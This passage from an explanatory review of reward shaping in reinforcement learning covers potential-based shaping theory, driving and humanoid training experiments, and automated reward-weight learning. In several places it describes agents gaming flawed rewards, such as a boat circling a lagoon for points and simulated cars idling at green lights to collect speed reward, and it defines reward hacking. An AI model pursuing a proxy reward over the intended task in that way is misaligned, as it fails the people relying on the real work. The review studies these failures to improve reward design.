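Suppose both learners take the step from state 2 to state 3 in the chain, with γ = 0.99, α = 0.5 and the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. The shaped learner starts at 0 and receives −1 + 2.94 = 1.94, so its estimate rises to 0.97. The other learner starts at 3 and receives −1, but its estimate for state 3 is already 6, so its target is −1 + 0.99 × 6 = 4.94. Its estimate rises halfway from 3 to 4.94, to 3.97, which is also an increase of 0.97.

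Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' estimates differ by Φ(s) after every step, as long as both have the same experiences. This difference is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, so the two would behave identically.

The equivalence explains how shaping can greatly change an agent's early behaviour without changing what it eventually learns. With a suitable learning rate and enough exploration, Q-learning converges to the right values whatever values its table starts with.

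Parr describes the damage from a bad potential as limited, because the optimal policy is unchanged. But Wiewiora warns that if the potential makes an agent's starting estimates too low, the time it needs to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy is of little use to an agent that learns this slowly. Optimistic estimates avoid the problem in deterministic environments, because the agent keeps trying actions that it has not yet found disappointing.

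For a task whose value estimates fit in a small table, Wiewiora recommends setting their starting values directly instead of changing the reward. This is harder with a neural network, which has no table to fill in. Shaping is still useful there because a designer can use any function of the state as a potential, even one the network can't easily represent.

### When a hint saves experience

Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee faster learning. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse when a designer's knowledge reduces the experience an agent needs. Their designer supplies an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value that is accurate to within a factor β:

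Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm builds on a method that gives rarely tried actions a bonus, which shrinks as the agent gains experience. It scales this bonus by Ṽ, so the agent explores unpromising states less. It also caps the agent's estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). Because the algorithm doesn't add F to the reward, the results apply to potential-based shaping only by analogy.

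The cap lets the agent stop exploring whole regions. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10, and the designer's estimate for a wrong corridor is 5. If β is 1.5, the corridor's value is capped at 7.5, so the agent soon stops entering it and never has to explore what lies beyond. If β is 2.5, the cap is 12.5, and the agent has to explore the corridor to find out that it is worse. When the cap is below the value of the best route, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of visits before the agent gives up on the corridor.

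Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total return an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. The main term of their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of states that the estimate can't rule out, so an estimate that rules out three-quarters of the states halves that term. The benefit also depends on the environment. An agent that starts in the middle of a long corridor can skip half of it if it knows which way the goal lies. An agent that starts at the end has only one way to go, and in simulations it gained less from the estimate.

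The researchers made their estimates by distorting optimal values they had already computed, so their tests show how useful a good hint can be, but not how easily a designer could write one.

### Runs that end

The proof by addition leaves a term γᵀΦ(last state), which vanishes only if the run goes on forever, but most training runs end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, both one step from a state with a potential of 0.

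| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ |
| Worthless | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000γ |

The agent chooses the worthless exit whenever γ is above about 0.1, even though the shaping reward is potential-based. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a run ends fixes this.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but found that this only moves the problem back one step, because the return then includes the potential of the state before the exit. In the chain, the agent would get an extra 8.73 for reaching the goal. That would do no harm with a single goal, but with several exits it could change which one the agent prefers. The penalty of 9 for reaching the goal takes back the earlier bonuses, but an engineer might think it was a mistake and delete it.

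A time limit also ends a run. Suppose the delivery robot has 100 steps, no discounting, and a potential of twice its square number. A robot that hovers next to the door until time runs out keeps a shaping reward of at least 16. A robot that delivers the parcel earns 10 for the delivery, but its potential drops to 0 at the door, so its total return is only 10. If the potential also drops to 0 when time runs out, hovering earns 0 and delivering still earns 10. The squares can keep their usual potentials until then.

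The rule also matters for groups of agents. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, the combinations of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. But Grześ shows that a non-zero potential at the end of a finite game can create a new equilibrium.

Another mistake, which Parr notes people sometimes make, is to leave γ out of the formula. Suppose an agent can wait in a state with a potential of 120, next to a goal with a reward of 100, with γ = 0.99 and no penalty per step. Finishing gives the agent 100 − 120 = −20. With the correct formula, waiting gives it −1.2 per step, or a discounted total of −120 if it waits forever, so it does better by finishing. If γ is left out, waiting forever gives a total of 0, which is better than the −20 for finishing.

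### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this can leave the optimal policy unchanged if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there. Suppose the potential of state 2 rises from 3 to 5 while the agent is in it. The agent gained 3γ on entering, so it should lose 3 on leaving, not 5. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover runs that end. Grześ's rule of setting the potential to zero at the end of a run covers that case.

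Potentials can also depend on the action, which makes the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Shaping then shifts the values of actions in the same state by different amounts, so the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one. To correct for this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's shaped value before choosing.

Harutyunyan and colleagues built on both extensions because designers often know which action to encourage but not how promising each state is. Advice about actions is hard to write as a potential. If a designer gives a recommended action a potential of 1 in each of two successive states, the shaping reward between them is 1 − 1 = 0 without discounting, so the agent gets no extra reward for following the advice on that step.

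Harutyunyan and colleagues' method learns the potential during training. It takes the designer's advice as a reward A(s, a), such as 1 for moving right or down, and learns to predict the return from −A. Once the predictions settle, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward matches the advice on average. They also claimed that if Φ started at 0, the agent could skip adding the potential back and still learn the best policy for the task.

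These two results can't both hold for arbitrary advice. If the shaping reward matches the advice, an agent that skips the correction is training on the task reward plus the advice. Ng and colleagues' converse implies that some advice will then change the optimal policy in some tasks.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The original proof used the starting value of Φ in the correction, but the correction depends on the current value, which changes throughout training. The earlier experiments hadn't exposed the error because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice worth 1 for moving away from it. The original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration.

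Adding back the current Φ restored the best policy, but in the same grid, an agent with this correction and good advice learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ negative, and Φ becomes more negative as learning goes on. The agent therefore adds back a more negative value than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which makes the recommended actions look worse.

Behboudian and colleagues' fix uses the advice to choose actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Their agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. The agent can then learn the best policy as usual, provided it keeps exploring. In their tests, the method worked with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice.

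The repair protects the best policy, but the designer still has to decide how quickly ξ falls. On the small grid, the best setting removed the advice after 5 runs when it was bad and after 50 when it was good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to find the setting by trial and error.

### Potentials based on everything the agent has seen

Some added rewards encourage exploration in general. One common kind rewards the agent for seeing things it can't predict, but the agent may then keep watching a television that switches channels at random. The usual theorem about keeping the optimal policy doesn't cover such rewards, because they depend on what the agent has already seen and not only on its current state.

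Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. They first apply this to meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn new tasks well. In that setting, a reward based on the agent's history is guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning if and only if it has the potential-based form.

In one experiment, the agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Rewarding it directly for each pull on whichever machine paid out first taught it to stick with that machine even when it was the worse one. Using the number of such pulls as a potential instead sped up training and still led to the best strategy.

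The proven guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning is weaker. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the best policy under the shaped reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. For example, a potential that can rise from 0 to 10 can make jumps of 0.1 or more at most 100 times. After the last such jump, shaping can't give any policy an advantage of 0.1 over another. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

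Their simplest example has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and 50 levers tried, pulling a lever it has already tried gives a shaping reward of −5, while pulling a new one gives −4.1, so the agent has a reason to try new levers. Once it has tried them all, every pull gives a shaping reward of −10, so the shaping no longer favours any lever.

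This potential doesn't return to 0 at the end of a run. Lidayan and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next run. They replace Grześ's rule with two requirements, that the potential has an upper limit and that it never falls.

They also tried three kinds of shaping on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the run ends when the car reaches the top or after 200 steps.

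| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | The car avoids the goal and keeps collecting the reward |
| The same distance as a potential | The best policy is safe, but learning is no faster |
| The greatest distance so far as a potential, smoothed | The best policy is safe and the car learns sooner |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary potential failed to help because it penalises the car for rolling back down, which the car has to do to gain speed. The greatest distance reached so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. Any ordinary potential is guaranteed to keep the optimal policy, so the benefit came from the designer's insight into the task.

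### A flaw in the task reward survives

All these guarantees compare the shaped reward with the task reward as written, and none involves the task metric. Lidayan and colleagues, for example, define reward hacking as maximising the combined reward at the expense of the underlying one. By that definition, the boat that circled in the lagoon wasn't hacking, because the game's score was its underlying reward.

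Suppose the delivery robot's designer treats the halfway bonus of 2 as part of the task reward. At γ = 0.9, the return from shuttling is then 1.72 higher than the return from delivering. Shaping with any potential function changes both returns by the same amount, so the gap stays the same.

The designer could solve this by turning the bonus into a potential of 2 on squares 5 to 9 and 0 everywhere else. Entering square 5 would then add 1.8 to the reward, and backing out of it would subtract 2. Delivering would have a return of 3.87 and shuttling 0, the same as with the delivery reward alone. This works only because the designer recognised the bonus as a hint. The theorem gives no way to tell which terms are hints, and applying it doesn't add a missing aim or correct the weights between real aims.

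How many designers make this separation is unclear. Parr's slides say that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, while Gupta and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form. The driving audit supports Gupta and colleagues, at least for driving, since none of the papers with shaping that it closely examined discussed policy invariance.

Potential-based shaping could even hide a flaw in the task reward for a while. A potential works like a set of starting estimates, so a low potential around the lagoon might keep a weak or briefly trained boat from discovering that circling yields high reward. A stronger learner, or the same one with more training, could still discover it. Good behaviour from a shaped agent is therefore weak evidence that its task reward is right.

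## Training experiments that compare shaped and simple rewards

Potential-based shaping provably keeps the best policy the same, but the proof doesn't show how much sooner an agent will find that policy. Researchers have measured this by training agents on the same task with different rewards, at first in grid worlds and later with simulated robots and cars.

### Grid worlds with a nearly perfect hint

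Ng and colleagues tested their method in the grid worlds for which they had designed potentials. In the simplest one, the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. They compared an agent without shaping, one with the full potential (an estimate of the steps remaining) and one with half that potential. The learning curves, which Klassen reproduces, show that both shaped agents reached the goal in fewer steps than the unshaped agent during the early runs, and that the full potential helped more than the halved one.

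The average reward for a single step shows why even half the potential helped. An attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, and moving one square closer to the goal raises the full potential by 1.25.

| Potential | Average reward, heading for the goal | Average reward, heading away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Full | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent's first rewards are the same whichever direction it moves. Halving the potential makes the estimate of the remaining steps wrong by a factor of two, but the agent still gets more reward for moving in the better direction.

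Ng and colleagues compared two potentials in the harder grid, where the agent has to collect four flags in order. One was a rough potential that rises only when the agent collects a flag, and the other was more finely tuned. Both sped up learning, but the finely tuned one sped it up more.

These tests favoured shaping. In an empty grid, the distance to the goal is nearly the whole solution, and designers seldom know that much about a task. A potential can also have the right shape but the wrong size. A University of Queensland textbook warns that potential-based shaping can lengthen learning as well as shorten it. It uses a potential that rises from 0 in the farthest corner to 1 at the goal. On a ten-by-ten grid the corners are 18 moves apart, so each move toward the goal would add only 0.06 to a step reward of −1. That potential suits a task whose rewards are around 1, but it would do little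 in Ng and colleagues' grid.

### A running robot that was easier to tune

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), tested shaping on a much harder problem. They trained a simulated humanoid with ten movable leg joints to run at up to about 3.5 metres per second. The task reward had eight terms. Two rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and the others penalised problems including jerky actions, high joint torques and falls.

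The researchers then added three common hints about posture: keep the body upright, keep it 0.60 metres high, and keep the legs straight and symmetrical. In one condition, the robot earned a bonus at every step for good posture. In another, the same bonus served as a potential, so the robot earned reward only for improving its posture. They trained ten robots in each condition and scored them on the task reward alone.

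| Added reward | Final task reward | Variance between runs | Average body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle | 2.025 | Not reported |
| Ordinary bonus | Slightly lowest | 1.905 | 0.596 m |
| Potential-based | Slightly highest | 0.946 | 0.639 m |

The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others. Its main advantage was that it was easier to tune, because its results changed far less when the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Raising the weight of an ordinary bonus made the robot give up task reward for posture. The bonus for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and rocks.

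The robots trained without hints ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell while turning at speed. Both kinds of hint straightened the legs. Jeon and colleagues think the inward stance helped the robots stay up early in training and then persisted. If so, the task reward was right but hard to learn from, which is the kind of problem potential-based shaping is meant to solve.

The potential-based version didn't strictly have policy invariance, however, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor γ out of the shaping formula. Including it made training unstable. With γ = 0.99, a robot that holds a posture with a potential of 1 gets a shaping reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, so it is slightly penalized for holding a good posture. Without γ, the shaping reward is 0.

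But over an endless run, an agent that still discounts its rewards by 0.99 then gets the same return, apart from a fixed starting amount, as if it received 1% of the potential as an ordinary bonus at every step. The hint therefore influenced the best policy about a hundredth as much as an ordinary bonus of the same size would have. Multiplying the potential by ten raises that to only a tenth. This may be why the results depended so little on the weights, and it suggests that designers can get most of the benefit without the exact formula.

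Scoring on the task reward also favours potential-based shaping, because a designer who values posture for its own sake might prefer the robot that kept its body at 0.60 metres. The result may not carry over to other tasks. The paper that introduced HEPO, a method for learning with heuristic rewards, found that policy-invariant methods often underperform.

### A car that waited at green lights

The most detailed case against dense hints comes from work on autonomous driving. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called Roach in the CARLA simulator. Its reward is the sum of five terms.

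| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus the difference from the desired speed divided by 6 m/s |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre of the planned route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian away from the route's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than a small amount |
| Ending | A penalty for crashes and other failures that end the run |

Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. The reward therefore teaches the agent to copy the rules. Knox and colleagues had called the earlier reward that this one builds on "somewhat supervisory".

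Zhang and colleagues reported that the speed term helped training substantially but also led Roach to repeat the rules' mistakes. On multi-lane freeways, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the rules treated them as obstacles. It also tended to crash after right turns, where the detection area missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right. Zhang and colleagues suggested replacing the speed term with something less artificial.

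In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained new agents on this reward, and some learned to stop at traffic lights and stay there when the lights turned green. The desired speed at a red light is 0, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward of 1 at every step. The reward for standing still drops to 0 when the light turns green, but lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly.

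Suppose a light is red 90% of the time. A waiting car then averages a reward of 0.9 per step, while a perfect driver gets 1. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 90 and 100, so perfect driving is still better. But a crash ends the run, so the driver gets no further reward. At ten steps per second, waiting is the better policy for any driver that crashes more often than about once every 90 seconds, as a beginner easily might.

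This fits what happened during training. An agent waited at green lights after about 2 million steps of experience, and many agents later stopped doing so as they improved. They still kept some of the habit. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second approaching a green light and sped up again after passing it, presumably because slowing down made it more likely to reach the next light while it was red.

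In Roach's training runs, the car got a new destination whenever it reached its current one, so it could keep collecting the speed reward as long as it avoided an infraction.

### A reward based on route completion

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward, also used to train their CaRL agent, that starts from progress along the route:

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes during the step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a penalty at the end of some runs.

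| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| On the pavement or in an oncoming lane | p = 0 |
| Away from the lane centre | p falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | p falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| About to hit something within a second | p = 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or turning | p falls to 0.5 if the car exceeds all six comfort limits |
| Collision or running a red light | The run ends and T = 1 |
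| Leaving the road, running a stop sign, taking a wrong turn or staying blocked | The run ends and T = 0 |

On a one-kilometre route, a car travelling at about 30 km/h covers 0.83 metres in a tenth of a second and earns 0.083 points. If it is 4 km/h over the limit, it earns half that. If it also exceeds three of the six comfort limits, another factor of 0.75 brings the reward down to 0.031.

Because the terms are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a zero on another. A stationary car can be perfectly centred and comfortable, but it earns 0 because it completes none of the route. The total is also limited to 100 points because each stretch of the route counts only once, so the car can no longer earn extra points by waiting for another red light.

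This reward is simpler than Roach's, but it isn't sparse. The car receives reward for almost every metre of progress, much as an agent with potential-based shaping does for each step closer to the goal. Jaeger and colleagues say their reward specifies what to do and not how to do it, but they include a penalty for leaving the lane centre, which Knox and colleagues count as shaping. Without this penalty, the agent still learned to drive, but it ignored lanes and its driving looked unnatural.

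The new reward would also fail one of Knox and colleagues' checks, because a car that crashes halfway through its route earns up to 49 points, while one that stays parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty, T, small so that agents early in training wouldn't lose reward by starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the reward for the rest of the route, but discounting shrinks that loss. With γ = 0.99 and the car at 30 km/h, a long stretch of remaining road is worth only about 8 points, so a crash loses the car about 9 points once T is included.

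### Results with small and large mini-batches

Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on both rewards with PPO. This algorithm collects experience, divides it into *mini-batches* and updates the neural network once per mini-batch, using the average over that mini-batch. Larger mini-batches make each update less noisy and let engineers spread the work over more machines.

In testing, the agents drove 36 CARLA routes with staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Each figure below is an average over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

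| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small mini-batches, the dense hints in the Roach reward helped, which agrees with earlier reports that simple driving rewards worked only on roads without other traffic. With larger mini-batches, the simple reward did better. The difference between the two best results, 38 and 34, is small compared with the variation between runs, but the fall from 34 to 2 is far too large to be noise.

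Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the summed reward has a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be much better. Under the Roach reward, a car parked in the centre of a clear lane gets 0 for speed and no penalties. If it drives at 3 metres per second, it gains 0.5 a step for speed, but it loses all of that as soon as it drifts one metre from the centre, and it may also crash. A car that can't yet steer therefore gains little by driving. Noise in small mini-batches might move the agent away from the policy of staying parked, while larger ones would average the noise out.

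That is a hypothesis, and the Roach agents may instead have been learning slowly because they received fewer updates. The researchers enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates, which cut the number of updates over 10 million samples from about 156,000 to 39,000. When training ended, the Roach agents had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. A longer run could have shown whether they were stuck or just slow. The CaRL agents improved despite the same cut in updates, so the choice of reward clearly mattered under either explanation.

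### What produced the score of 64

Larger mini-batches allowed Jaeger and colleagues to train on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as before, in a week on eight graphics cards. The final CaRL agent had a driving score of 64, against 22 for Roach with its original settings. The two agents differed in several ways besides the reward.

| Successive changes | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 22 |
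| PPO settings borrowed from Atari games, and a different way of choosing the final action | 34 |
| CaRL reward with a mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Fewer passes over the data and a modified network | 41 |
| Wider view of the road at lower resolution | 31 |
| 300 million samples with a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

The new reward and larger mini-batch together added 4 points directly, while the increase in scale added 33. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the reward made the larger scale possible. That is plausible, but they didn't train an agent on the Roach reward with 300 million samples, so the reward's contribution to the final score is unknown. Changes can also depend on each other. For example, the wider view lowered the score with 10 million samples, but Jaeger and colleagues found it important for getting above 50 at the larger scale.

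The final agent also crashed less often than Roach. Its collision rate was 0.36 with vehicles, against Roach's 2.42, and 0.01 with pedestrians, against 0.45. A rule-based driver still had a higher driving score, 73, but it used information about each staged hazard that the other agents didn't have.

### A summed reward that did better

In a second simulator, nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues found that a summed reward could beat their own. NuPlan starts each scene from a recording of real traffic and runs it for 15 seconds. CaRL first needed an extra term because a car had no more reward to lose once it finished its route, so it drove aggressively to get there. The researchers added a bonus for surviving each step, which made up 60% of the total available reward.

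They then trained another version for nuPlan's official score, which adds up progress, safety margin, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Its reward added these terms with the same weights as the score instead of multiplying them. It scored 93.1 with traffic that reacted to the car, compared with 90.6 for the original. It also trained on twice as many samples, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

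Jaeger and colleagues think the sum did little harm in nuPlan because the car starts each scene at the speed of the human driver in the recording, not standing still. If it stops, traffic that only replays a recording may hit it. In preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made driving worse in CARLA, where standing still is safer. The comparison supports the local-optimum explanation, although the researchers published no figures for the CARLA tests. It also suggests that designers can sometimes remove a local optimum by changing the starting conditions in training, without changing the reward.

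### How much the benchmark measures

A rule-based planner with no learned parts also does well in nuPlan. It generates 15 possible manoeuvres by following the lane at different speeds, predicts the outcome of each over the next four seconds and picks the best. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that it beats CaRL on Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenes, by 92.1 to 90.6.

They call this a clear win, which overstates a gap of 1.5 points, and the version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan scored higher than both. But their criticism of the benchmark is convincing. If a car can score over 90 by staying in its lane and braking in time, the score is a poor measure of how well a learned policy negotiates with other drivers. This criticism weakens the case for CaRL in nuPlan, but not the comparison of rewards in CARLA, where all the agents faced the same staged hazards.

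Distelzweig and colleagues built a harder test, BehaviorBench, with 1,000 scenes of merging, blocked lanes and dense traffic. The rule-based method scored only 24 on it when the other cars followed simple rules, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 45. That policy learned from their simple three-term reward through *self-play*, in which copies of it drive all the cars.

The policy did much worse in unfamiliar traffic. The table gives results for one trained policy on the 1,000 interactive scenes.

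| Who drives the other cars | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| Simple rules | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| A model that imitates people | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| A cautious learned policy | 69.6% | 5.1% |
| Recordings of real drivers | 63.7% | 21.2% |

The test in the last row is partly unfair to the policy, because recorded cars don't brake or swerve to avoid anyone. The results in the other rows are harder to excuse. The policy learned to drive well among copies of itself in training, but the simple reward didn't prevent it from relying on their behaviour.

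### Simple and complex rewards in self-play

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy on a more complex reward that added hints and further aims. Both policies used the same network design and trained for 100 billion steps, counting each car's steps separately.

| Term | Simple weight | Complex weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Collision, before a further penalty for speed | 0.5 | 3 |
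| Leaving the road | 0.5 | 3 |
| Each of three comfort limits exceeded in a step | 0 | 0.05 |
| Facing along the lane | 0 | 0.025 |
| Staying near the lane centre | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Moving forward along the lane | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | 0 | 0.005 |
| Each step in motion | 0 | 0.000025 |

With the simple reward, the collision rate was close to zero among copies of the policy but about ten times higher among rule-based cars, and it didn't improve steadily with more training. With the complex reward, the gap was larger, so the extra terms didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar traffic. But the comparison is a poor test of whether those terms caused the larger gap, because the complex reward also made the basic penalties for colliding and leaving the road six times as large.

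The weights are also hard to compare by eye, because the comfort weight is much smaller than the reward for reaching the goal but applies at every step, while the goal reward is given only once. The policy trained with the simple reward exceeded about 72% of the comfort limits it could have exceeded. Under the complex reward, driving that roughly for five seconds would subtract about 5.4 points, more than five times the reward for reaching the goal.

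The simple reward also has a drawback. On the interactive scenes with rule-based traffic, its policy scored about 28 out of 100 for comfort and 69 for keeping in line with the lane, while the rule-based method scored about 91 and 96. A designer who leaves an aim out of the reward doesn't have to choose a weight for it, but another part of the system then has to handle it. With the rule-based method in charge and the learned policy as a fallback, the combination scored 57 in the same traffic.

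The researchers also varied individual weights in the policy that receives them as inputs. Turning off the comfort penalty raised violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per run, as expected, but also made the car 0.84 metres per second faster. Halving the speed limit added 4.21 comfort violations per run, presumably because the car braked more often to stay under it. Cutting the lane alignment weight to a fiftieth of its value had almost no effect. A policy trained from scratch on one setting might behave differently.

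### When dense hints help

An agent with little experience benefits most from a hint, because it rarely finds the behaviour that earns the task reward. The grid worlds and the Roach reward at a mini-batch of 256 are examples. The learning algorithm probably matters too. PPO adds up actual rewards over long stretches of a run, which may make up for missing hints. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that their simple reward could be harder to learn from with algorithms like Q-learning, which rely more on step-by-step predictions, but they didn't test any of these algorithms.

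With plenty of data, the agent can discover more for itself, and errors in the shaped reward become the larger problem. A car rewarded for matching the speed chosen by a set of rules gains little by driving better than those rules, however long it trains. The Roach reward is good evidence of this because its developers traced particular driving errors to errors in the rules.

Summed rewards can work at large scale. According to Jaeger and colleagues, GigaFlow, a driving system trained by self-play on about a trillion samples, used a sum of terms with randomly varied weights and scored 93.8 in nuPlan with reactive traffic. The running humanoid also learned from a sum of terms, using about 98,000 steps of experience from 4,096 simulated robots for each round of updates. Engineers have trained walking robots at a similar scale on rewards with few terms, but did not compare them with rewards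 with many. A summed reward seems most likely to cause trouble when an easy but useless behaviour, such as staying parked, earns more than a clumsy attempt at the task.

None of the driving experiments tests potential-based shaping. Roach's hints were ordinary bonuses and penalties, so its failures don't show that a policy-invariant version would have failed too. A fair test would train the same network on the CaRL reward alone, with Roach's hints added as ordinary terms, and with the same hints added as potentials, using the same data and number of updates each time.

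## Methods that set or write the shaping reward automatically

An engineer who tunes a reward by hand repeatedly changes it and judges the resulting agent. Researchers have automated the changes by having an algorithm adjust the weights of a hand-written shaping reward, using a constraint to limit how much a heuristic reward reduces task performance, or having a language model write the reward function. Each method still needs something to replace the engineer's judgment, usually a task metric that a program can compute.

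### Learning the weights

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, treat the weights as something to learn alongside the policy. Their method, BiPaRS, starts with a task reward r and a shaping reward f that somebody has already written. It trains the agent on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

The weight z can vary with the state and action, and it can be negative. An inner loop improves the policy under this combined reward. An outer loop then adjusts z to raise the return under r alone.

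The weights affect the task return only through the policy, so the outer loop has to estimate how a change in z would alter what the agent learns. Hu and colleagues give three approximations. One multiplies the effect of z on a single policy update by the effect of that update on the task return. Another also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. The third makes z an input to the policy, so the algorithm can calculate the effect of z on the policy directly.

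Suppose an agent chooses between going forward, for a task reward of 1, and going back, for 0. It starts by choosing each half the time. A designer mistakenly adds a shaping reward of 1 for going back. With a shaping weight of z = 1, both actions earn 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. A slightly higher z would push the policy towards going back and lower the task return, so the outer loop reduces z. At z = 0, the designer's mistake has no effect. At z = −1, going back earns −1, so the shaping reward now favours going forward, and the gap between the two actions is 2, twice what the task reward alone provides.

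Hu and colleagues found a similar result on cart-pole, in runs of up to 200 steps, with a shaping reward that had the wrong sign. It subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's lean. Agents that used this reward unchanged did badly throughout training. BiPaRS learned negative weights for it, and in the version of the task with continuous actions, two of its three variants eventually balanced the pole for about 180 steps. With a correct shaping reward, the same two variants raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8.

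A single learned weight worked better than a separate weight for each state, and led to faster learning, when the shaping reward was right in every state or wrong in every state. The state-dependent weights did better only when the researchers made the shaping reward right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

The outer loop also needs the task return to differ between policies. On cart-pole it does, because an untrained agent constantly drops the pole and loses a point each time. If an untrained agent never succeeds at a task, every policy it tries has the same task return, and the outer loop has no basis for changing the weights. BiPaRS is therefore better suited to correcting a shaping reward that may be wrong than to solving a task whose reward is almost always zero.

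*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two loops, but its outer loop chooses the shaping parameters by a validation score so that the policy works beyond its training environments. This addresses a problem related to the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, as long as the validation environments resemble those where the policy will be used.

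Theory hasn't kept up with these methods. Bahrpeyma separates methods that add a changing term to the task reward from methods that replace it, and points out that the policy invariance results apply directly only to additions. Even for additions, Bahrpeyma also finds little theory on how a changing reward interacts with neural networks and stored experience, or on how fast the reward can change before learning becomes unstable. BiPaRS adds to the task reward, but its weighted hints needn't be potential-based, so it has no general guarantee of policy invariance.

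### Learning a dense reward from successes and failures

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do without a hand-written hint. Their method records which attempts succeeded and trains a classifier to tell the states and actions of successful attempts from those of failed ones. The agent's reward at each step is then

success reward + λ × log(frequency in successes ÷ frequency in failures)

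with a cap on how large the logarithm can be in either direction. If the gripper is around a handle at some step in 30% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, being there adds λ × log 3, or about 1.1λ. A situation that is equally common in both adds nothing.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, any policy that is best under this reward is also best at succeeding. The proof relies on the fact that if an action once led to success from some state, the agent can do the same again and succeed again. In an environment with randomness, a reckless action might have succeeded once by luck, and the learned reward could then encourage it.

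In tests on π0, a pretrained model for controlling robots, the method roughly halved the time reinforcement learning needed. On physical robots, it often worked where the success reward alone failed. Starting from a pretrained policy helps because the classifier needs some successes to learn from. If every attempt has failed, the formula gives every state the same penalty, so it provides no guidance.

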